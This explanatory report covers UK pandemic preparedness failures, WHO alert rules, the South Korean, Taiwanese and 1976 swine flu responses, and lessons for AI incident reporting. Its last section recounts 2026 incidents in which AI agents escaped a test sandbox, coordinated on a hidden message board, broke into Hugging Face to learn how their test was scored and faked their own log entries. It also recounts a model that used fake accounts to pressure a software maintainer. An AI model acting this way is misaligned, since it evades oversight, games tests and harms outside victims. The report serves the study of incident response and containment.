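Many witnesses, including former prime minister David Cameron, Osborne, Hunt and Whitty, blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett partly agreed. She identified three mistaken beliefs that officials, ministers and advisers had shared: that the UK was well prepared, that preparing for influenza was enough, and that they did not need to study measures such as distancing in advance. Two witnesses rejected the groupthink explanation: Jenny Harries, head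 of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures.

Hallett held the leaders of the responsible organisations principally at fault, and herself pointed out that "groupthink" only describes an outcome. The explanation suits people who were in charge because it spreads the blame equally. The way government asked for advice was a more specific cause. Scientific committees mostly answered the questions that departments put to them, and Whitty said it would have been very surprising for a committee to propose something as drastic as lockdown between emergencies unless a senior politician had asked. No politician asked, partly because the strategy assumed that the spread could not be stopped.

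Hallett recommended using "red teams", groups of outsiders who challenge official plans. Red teams would help only if they could choose their own questions. Some of the groups that had already challenged the risk assessments had little say in what they examined.

### The decisions of early 2020

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covered what governments did once the virus appeared. According to Fox's *UK's Covid response was 'too little, too late'*, it found that the early response suffered from "a lack of information and a lack of urgency". The report called February 2020 "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair any COBR meetings that month, and that government activity slowed over the school half-term holiday.

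On 16 March the government asked people to avoid social contact and told households with symptoms to isolate. On 23 March it ordered everyone to stay at home. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* summarises a finding that the country might have avoided a lockdown altogether if the voluntary measures had started before 16 March. It also reports the finding that a lockdown was inevitable by the time ministers acted, and that waiting another week for it led to about 23,000 more deaths in England.

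The second finding came from modelling. Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* reports that the comparison was between a lockdown on 23 March and one a week earlier, counting deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. Models of this kind use recorded deaths and other data to estimate how many people caught the virus each day and how many others they infected. Modellers then rerun the epidemic with the lockdown's effect on transmission moved a week earlier, and subtract one death toll from the other. The difference is large because infections were doubling every few days in mid-March.

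The main objection is that people had begun to stay at home before the law required it. If the advice of 16 March was already bringing infections down, a model in which the lockdown caused the fall overestimates what an earlier lockdown would have achieved. But this does not excuse the delay, because the government could have given the same advice earlier.

The figure of 23,000 also depends on its cut-off date, because some of the people whom an earlier lockdown protected in the spring would have caught the virus in the autumn, before vaccines were available, and died. It leaves out any harm that lockdown itself did to health, schooling or incomes. Acting a week earlier would probably have saved many lives that spring, but the figure is much less certain than it appeared in the headlines.

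People who accept the estimate can still disagree about how much blame ministers deserve. On 16 March, ministers had poor data, a strategy based on the belief that the spread could not be stopped, and no developed alternative. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports Hallett's conclusion that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives but became inevitable only because of what all four UK governments had done and failed to do. By that reasoning, some of the deaths from the week's delay stem from planning failures in the previous decade.

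### Changes since the pandemic

The government made some changes before Hallett reported. In October 2021 it created the UK Health Security Agency as a permanent organisation for responding to large health emergencies. The 2022 risk assessment included broader scenarios for pandemics and new diseases.

Hallett's first report made ten recommendations. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, all four governments replied by her six-month deadline in January 2025. She wrote back to each in March, and they sent progress updates in July 2025 and January 2026. Her third recommendation was to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. The 2026 public risk register still scores risks by their reasonable worst case, so this change is incomplete at best.

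She also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government held one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. She recommended that each exercise be followed by a public report within three months and an action plan within six months that names who will do what. These deadlines matter more than the size of the exercise, since Cygnus was large and thorough, yet most of its lessons had not been fully acted on more than three years later.

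People outside government can now follow some of the work on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations. The Cabinet Office's page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated in November 2026, links to a public progress dashboard. The campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice has built its own tracker, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*.

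The UK Covid-19 Inquiry finished its hearings in March 2026 and will keep publishing reports until 2027. Its July report covered how governments bought medical supplies and equipment, and its October report covered adult social care (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2026). *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes*, published in a critical newsletter (The System on Trial, 2026), summarises the October report, which counted more than 43,000 care home deaths involving Covid-19 between March 2020 and July 2022. The report also found that the social care recommendations from Exercise Cygnus in 2016 were unfinished when the virus arrived. Until mid-April 2020, no policy required hospitals to test or isolate patients before discharging them to care homes. Nobody can say how many of those deaths better follow-up to Cygnus would have prevented, but officials had more than three years' warning that social care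 was a weak point.

### What carries over to AI

Governments could easily repeat Britain's mistake with scenarios when they prepare for AI. A government might prepare in detail for criminals who use AI to attack a bank and for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but have nothing ready for an AI agent that breaks into computers without anyone telling it to. Adding more scenarios helps, but no list will be complete. Whitty and other witnesses argued for building capabilities that work in many situations, as testing and contact tracing do for infections. For AI, these might include being able to reach a developer's engineers at night or find out quickly which hospitals use a particular model.

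Exercises on AI need the follow-up that Cygnus lacked. Each lesson should have a named owner and a deadline, and someone outside the department should count how many have been acted on. Responsibility for responding to an AI failure is also likely to be split, because the failure could affect hospitals, banks and power stations at once, and the ministry that deals with technology companies may have no authority over any of them.

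British planners had a record of more than a century of pandemics, with estimates of how many people each had killed. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so failing to foresee a scenario would be more excusable, and estimates of likelihood and deaths deserve less trust.

Prevention also works differently for AI systems, because governments can regulate the companies that build them, while a virus like the one behind Covid-19 has no manufacturer. A government can require a developer to test a model before release, or to withdraw it afterwards if the developer runs it on its own computers. The 2011 strategy's assumption that nobody can stop the spread did a lot of damage, and it is even harder to defend for models that developers run themselves. It is more realistic for models that anyone can download, since a developer cannot recall the copies.

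## Watching for outbreaks: the WHO alarm, South Korea, Taiwan and the 1976 swine flu

British planners assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. But a government has far more choices if it learns of an outbreak after 50 cases than after 50,000, and outbreak monitoring is meant to provide that early warning. The process has several steps, and a delay at any of them holds up the later ones. It usually begins when a doctor sees several patients with the same odd pneumonia and tells the local health office. A laboratory tests samples for known diseases and, if it cannot identify the cause, sends them to a national laboratory. Meanwhile, investigators trace the people the patients have met. National officials then decide whether to tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, which can warn other countries.

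### What a country must report

The rules for that last step are in the International Health Regulations, a treaty that countries rewrote in 2005 after China had kept quiet about SARS for months. Every country must have an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event, using four questions in an annex to WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005):

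- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. For five patients with a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, the answer to the first two would be yes, so officials can't wait until they know the cause. But the 24 hours begin only when officials have finished their assessment, so if doctors are afraid to report what they see, weeks can pass without any official missing a deadline.

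WHO can also follow up news reports and ask a country to confirm them, but it cannot send inspectors without the country's consent. Only its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country first. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who can then declare an emergency even if the country objects.

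The declaration has little legal force. The director-general must issue recommendations, for instance on screening travellers, but countries do not have to follow them. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them.

### Thirty days from notice to alarm

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO staff find a public notice from Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases |
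| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China gives WHO details of the cluster |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22 and 23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and splits, and the director-general does not declare an emergency |
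| 30 January | The committee meets again, and the director-general declares an emergency |

Doctors in Wuhan had noticed the unusual pneumonia in December, and on 3 January the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues.

The committee that split in January asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, because WHO could only declare an emergency or not declare one. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. An intermediate level might have allowed WHO to issue an alert during those eight days.

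It is unclear whether a milder first alert would have changed what governments did. WHO raised its full alarm on 30 January, but many governments, including Britain's, did little until March, when WHO began to use the word "pandemic", which then had no legal effect under the Regulations. Governments that ignored the highest alert might have ignored a lower one too, or treated it as permission to wait. A milder first alert might still encourage countries to report outbreaks sooner by reducing their fear of travel restrictions, which dozens of countries imposed on China against WHO's advice.

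### A higher level and an unfinished treaty

The 2024 amendments to the Regulations, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add a "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the director-general must first find that there is an international emergency. The disease must also have spread widely within several countries, overwhelmed their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also require rapid international action across the whole of government and society.

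This level is above the old alarm, but the committee had wanted one below it. It would not have resolved the split of January 2020, when members disagreed about whether the outbreak was an international emergency at all. The words "at high risk" at least allow an early declaration. Some smaller changes may matter more for monitoring. For example, if a country refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other governments what it knows.

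The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. The United States had started the process. More than 100 countries then proposed or endorsed over 300 changes, as *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* recounts. The United States ultimately rejected the amendments formally, as did a few other countries that mainly cited national sovereignty (South Centre, 2025).

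WHO's member states adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries still have to agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and then ratify the treaty. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Sharing has broken down before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

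Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that the negotiators were still divided on 2 November 2026. African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, with manufacturers getting access only after they sign a contract to share the benefits. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that companies may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway, but replied that countries share faster when they can see what they will get back. Eleven days later, the negotiators recommitted themselves to finishing the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

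### South Korea after MERS

An international alarm helps only if a country is ready to act on it, and South Korea was not ready in 2015. One traveller brought MERS into the country, 186 people caught it, and 38 of them died. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* puts the loss in tourism revenue alone at $2.6 billion. According to *Infectious disease-related laws*, MERS was not on the legal list of infectious diseases when doctors confirmed the first patients. Government auditors found that investigators had started late and stopped early, without considering that the virus might spread inside hospitals.

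Testing was also slow to expand. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that the national disease agency did every test itself until 30 May, when 17 local government laboratories joined in. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, when the outbreak was near its peak. Because of the shortage of laboratories, infected people may have exposed others while they waited for results.

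The government then changed the law. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* lists stronger powers to investigate outbreaks, better infection control in hospitals and compensation for hospitals' losses. Compensation supports monitoring because a hospital that loses money by reporting an outbreak has a reason not to report it. Another new provision required the government to publish information about infections during an emergency. South Korea also introduced emergency use authorisation, which lets laboratories use a new test before it is fully approved.

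South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. Officials opened the emergency procedure for test kits at the end of January, and laboratories could use the first approved kit six days later, on 4 February, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. The country then had 16 confirmed cases. By the end of February, it could run more than 15,000 tests a day.

On 18 February, a woman in the South Korean city of Daegu tested positive for COVID-19, and investigators traced thousands of infections to her church. New cases reached about 900 a day at the end of the month and fell to around 100 a day by mid-March, without a national stay-at-home order. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* reports 633 testing sites, some of them drive-through clinics.

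The United States also had emergency authorisation for tests and confirmed its first case within a day of South Korea. But its disease agency sent out faulty kits, and the emergency rules required other laboratories to get permission before using their own tests. The regulator did not relax this requirement until 29 February. An emergency procedure can therefore cause delay as well as prevent it, and South Korea gained more from having worked out with manufacturers how to use its procedure quickly than from having the procedure itself.

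Fast tracing reduced privacy. Officials published infected people's movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify them, and South Korea's human rights commission objected in March 2020.

### Taiwan after SARS

Taiwan acted even earlier. SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003, and the authorities sealed off a Taipei hospital with staff and patients inside. The next year the government set up a command centre where health, border and transport officials could work together.

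On 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the cluster, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before its first confirmed case. A week later it linked travel records to health insurance records, so a doctor could see whether a coughing patient had been in Wuhan. By 6 February it had barred entry to visitors from all of mainland China.

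Taiwan did all this from outside WHO, which excludes it from membership because of China's objections. Its officials emailed WHO on 31 December to ask about the outbreak and mentioned that Wuhan had isolated the patients. Taiwan later said that any health professional would have taken this as a hint that the disease spread between people. WHO replied that the email contained no such warning. Both accounts fit the email's text, and WHO might have been less likely to overlook an explicit warning.

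### Explaining the low death tolls

| Place | Recorded Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 7 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | About 900 | About 18 |
| Japan | About 3,500 | Under 30 |
| United Kingdom | More than 70,000 | More than 1,000 |

The gap in death rates between Britain and the two well-prepared countries is too large to be explained by differences in counting. But the table also includes Japan, which had a low death rate even though it tested far fewer people than South Korea in the first months, so something other than mass testing must have helped. Many people in East Asia already wore masks, in South Korea partly because of air pollution and seasonal dust. Obesity, which makes severe Covid-19 more likely, is less common in East Asia than in Britain. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so their borders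 are easier to control, although Britain also has few land crossings and made little use of that advantage.

The gap with Britain narrowed later. By mid-2023 South Korea had recorded about 35,000 deaths and Taiwan more than 17,000, most of them after the Omicron variant arrived. Per person, that was still only a fifth to a quarter of the British toll. Delaying the virus in 2020 probably saved many lives, because most people had been able to get a vaccine by the time Omicron spread. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from early warning, because both governments also controlled their borders and people in both places remembered the last outbreak.

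### The pandemic that never came

In 1976 the United States also detected a new virus early and reacted quickly, but the virus disappeared. The health secretary asked two Harvard professors to review what had happened, and much of this account comes from their report, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), *The Swine Flu Affair*.

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with coughs and fevers. Martin Goldfield, the state's chief epidemiologist, bet the senior Army doctor that they had influenza, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to prove him wrong. The laboratory found the usual strain in some samples and a virus it could not identify in others. Goldfield sent those to the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta, which on 12 February identified swine flu in four recruits. One of them had died after going on an overnight hike while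 ill. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 had immunity.

Investigators searched for cases in the rest of New Jersey, at other Army camps and, through WHO, in other countries. They found one death, 13 illnesses and perhaps 500 infections, all at Fort Dix.

On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, met his vaccine advisers. Most of them thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not tell each other. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

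Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next season's supply and usually slaughtered the roosters afterwards. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that once the roosters were gone, production could not restart for months. Sencer's memo of 13 March presented the whole plan, from making the vaccine to injecting 213 million people, as one "go or no go" decision.

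The warning became more alarming as officials passed it up the government. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that there was evidence "there will be a major flu epidemic" and that projections showed a million American deaths. The advisers had not agreed on either claim. An adviser who thought a pandemic had a 2 per cent chance of happening, and a 2 per cent chance of being as severe as 1918 if it did, would have put the chance of another 1918 at 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

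Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, and injections began on 1 October. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season, but nobody found any spread of swine flu.

In November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. The state's immunisation officer called the CDC, which showed no interest in a single case. Within a week he had three more cases, one of them fatal, and other states were reporting cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* later counted 532 patients who fell ill soon after vaccination and estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Among the 40 million people vaccinated,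 that is about 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg give a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths. In a real pandemic those risks would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefit.

The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, appointed a replacement for Sencer. When his department proposed a modest flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". The effect on the public is less certain. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* describes lasting damage to public confidence and willingness to seek vaccines. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the net effect was small, but admitted that nobody had good information.

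### Making the vaccine and using it

Neustadt and Fineberg's main lesson is that the government made two decisions at once. The egg deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Officials could have ordered production in March and delayed mass vaccination until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that making the vaccine was a kind of insurance and did not commit anyone to vaccinating the whole country.

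Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine and rejected the idea. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after vaccination, but an infected person falls ill within days and may board a plane in the meantime. Even officials in sceptical states estimated they would need up to two months to plan and vaccinate, and many people could die in that time. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza researcher who had advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

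This objection was strong in March but weakened over the year. By October the southern hemisphere had had a winter without swine flu, but the programme had no agreed point at which such news would change the plan. Sencer and Millar still argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and they put the direct cost at under $500 million in 2006 money, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious debate. South Korea's test kits are a better model, because they can be stored until needed without harming anyone.

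### What carries over to AI

Governments could adopt the four questions for AI almost unchanged. If an AI agent does something both serious and unexpected, they could require its developer to notify the authorities within a day, even if its engineers do not yet know why. Companies will have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as countries that fear travel bans, so the rules should not leave a company worse off for reporting honestly than for staying silent.

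Separating preparation from action also applies to AI. A government can agree with data-centre companies on how to cut off a dangerous customer, rehearse the procedure and write down what would trigger it, without cutting anyone off. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a guest article by the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil, criticised a 2023 American order, since revoked, for providing for tests to detect dangerous models but leaving open what the government should do if it found one.

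The biggest difference between monitoring disease and monitoring AI is who holds the evidence. Thailand did not need China's permission to test a sick traveller, and Goldfield could check the Army's diagnosis in a state laboratory. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including internal test results and records of what agents have done. Outsiders can test a model once the public can use it, and the victim of a break-in has its own records, but outsiders have nothing to test while a dangerous model is still inside the company. WHO has no right to inspect, which weakens disease monitoring, and an AI monitor with the same limits might see almost nothing until the harm had begun. It would need a legal right to see developers' records, or its own staff inside the companies.

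Laboratories can also identify a known virus reliably, while nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model will misbehave. A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. AI incidents can move faster than epidemics. An AI agent can break into a computer in minutes, while WHO's committee took a week to meet again in January 2020.

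## The break-ins by AI agents in 2026: who noticed and who was told

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (AI systems that act by themselves to complete a task) broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. In the largest case, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during the company's own tests and during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

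The table gives the main dates. A dash means only that the table has no date, not that nothing happened.

| Incident | Break-in | Detection | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face: week of 13 July. OpenAI: 19 to 20 July | 20 July, from OpenAI | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
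| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June | – | September | September (the government was the victim) | 24 September |
| Four incidents in Anthropic's tests | – | – | – | – | 30 July to 9 September |
| Claude in the UK institute's test | July | – | – | The institute is part of the government | October (the institute's analysis) |

### Three weeks of alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, includes a detailed timeline.

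In May, agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

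The service crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the holes they knew about and reported the flaw to the outside company that makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the agents' messages mattered.

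The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They copied passwords, private code and some internal data. The alert of 27 June had given OpenAI two weeks' warning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because a mistake in the test had made their tasks impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they recognised that this was outside their task.

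METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. There were too many transcripts for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so the dates of the early alerts come only from the company.

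### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. They advise other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

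On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders took about five and a half hours to start shutting down the tests, and the agents gained more access in the meantime. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of the passwords, and its own records contained the name of an OpenAI computer.

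The victim could see the attack but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI had the evidence to show this but did not connect it to an attack. Once the two compared records, they identified the source within a day. A government office that received reports from both could have made the same match, but only if OpenAI had reported the trouble it had on 27 June or 5 July.

### What governments could see

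Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI made contact. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. Even if the FBI began work immediately, Hugging Face could not yet tell it where the agents came from.

The White House played a small role in the first days. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote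 to ask Altman for a briefing, concerned that OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. By then the company had stopped training and running the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI and Hugging Face had handled the containment themselves, and state investigations and lawsuits came later.

Australia's government learned even later, in September, of a break-in that happened in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent opened public and non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said learning of it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*).

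The government then reacted quickly and publicly. Albanese complained to Altman and described the break-in in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) adds that the prime minister ordered a forensic investigation.

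Australia did not depend entirely on OpenAI to learn of the breach, because the website was its own. Any traces the agent left would have been in government records for at least two months, and apparently nobody recognised them. Hugging Face did much better at detecting its attack, but that attack was far noisier and the company had AI sorting its security signals. Some of the delay may also have occurred within the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

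Only the British government had direct access to a test. In July its AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted.

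The institute could then rerun the scenario with changes, which no other government could do. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Governments that rely on a company's announcement cannot run such checks. But having its own testers did not keep Britain safe from incidents, since this one came from the government's own test.

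Direct access to records is also less useful if agents can tamper with them. METR found that the OpenAI agents had studied how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read those records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked entries, all on a small scale. Investigators need the records to learn how serious an incident was, so the records have to be kept where the agents cannot reach them.

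### Detection, escalation and containment

Researchers had written plans for events like these. The most relevant is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which the research organisation RAND published a year before the attack on Hugging Face. It defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It divides preparedness and response into detection, escalation and containment.

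Somani and colleagues warned that governments and developers had not agreed on which warning signs to look for. Developers relied on pre-release tests and their own monitoring, with little outside checking. The report recommended shared criteria, better tests and more information sharing.

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts before the attack, so detection worked better than the report might have led readers to expect. But the report treats testing mainly as a way to find danger, and in 2026 the tests themselves caused it. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, so a government that checks models only before release would have missed it. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the tests ran without them.

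Escalation means passing a warning to people who can act on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

This stage failed worst at OpenAI. On 27 June the people who saw the alert had no rule that made agents' use of a secret message board a reason to stop the test, so they used their judgement and let it continue. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the software's maker within a day of finding the damage, because the industry has long had a routine for reporting flaws, but it was still working out what to do about misbehaving agents. It is now writing triggers based on severity and deciding who may stop a test. The four steps it lists include notifying affected parties but do not mention governments.

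RAND's report called for fast, flexible containment measures, but warned that they may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. OpenAI had an advantage because the models ran on its own computers. Responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day, but they found another version from the same family of models still running on 29 July.

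*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) goes further by grading the measures. The lowest level consists of closer monitoring and isolating the affected systems. The middle level includes cutting off networks and denying an AI system computing power. At the highest level, governments would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction or something comparable. Everything OpenAI did in July belongs to the lowest level.

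The paper also separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. In adversarial incidents, it recommends that officials authorise each measure deliberately and keep it in place until they have verified that lifting it is safe. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers that are quick to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge.

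The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category well. The agents deliberately got around controls, but they did so to pass a broken test. Responders could not have worked out in the first hours which category fit better. A circuit breaker would have helped in either case. If the tests had stayed off after 5 July until somebody understood what the agents had been doing, the attack would probably not have happened. Keeping them off would have delayed some research.

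### When to involve other countries

Neither plan specifies exactly when a national problem becomes an international one. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that officials would work through in order, like the four questions in the health regulations. The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which mobilises an international response; "alert", which shares information or offers help; and "discard", which means no international action is needed.

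The table covers the Hugging Face attack as it stood late on 20 July, by which time OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. Several answers are judgements that another assessor could reasonably dispute.

| Criterion | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes, with high confidence | Continue |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Yes, because the proposal excludes no field | Continue |
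| 3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? | Probably not, because OpenAI was shutting the tests down | Continue |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern? | Yes, with the events of 27 June and 5 July | Assess the harm together |
| 5a. Is there harm of a recognised kind? | Yes, to privacy | Check severity |
| 5b. Is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | Probably level 3, "substantial" | Continue |
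| 6. Does stopping its spread need other countries? | Probably not, because the attack was over and there was no clear harm in a second country | Continue |
| 7. Does permanent harm have consequences abroad? | Nobody can undo the copying of private code, but no effects abroad were confirmed | Continue |
| 8. Was there a near miss that could recur elsewhere? | Yes | Alert |

The third criterion covers three dangers that Gomez and colleagues think are too urgent for officials to wait for proof of harm. The first is expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) when nobody has confirmed that it is contained. The third is a developer that cannot confirm it can stop or correct its system. OpenAI's timeline lists no theft of weights.

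Under the fourth criterion, two incidents with the same technical cause count as a pattern if they occur within about 30 days. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July were 22 days apart and involved the same test and the same internal service. For the eighth criterion, the agents held passwords to the production systems of a platform that developers around the world use, and they could have done far more damage. Other AI developers run similar tests.

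It would have been reasonable to alert other governments on 20 July and tell them to ask their own developers about similar tests. Anthropic made its first disclosure ten days later.

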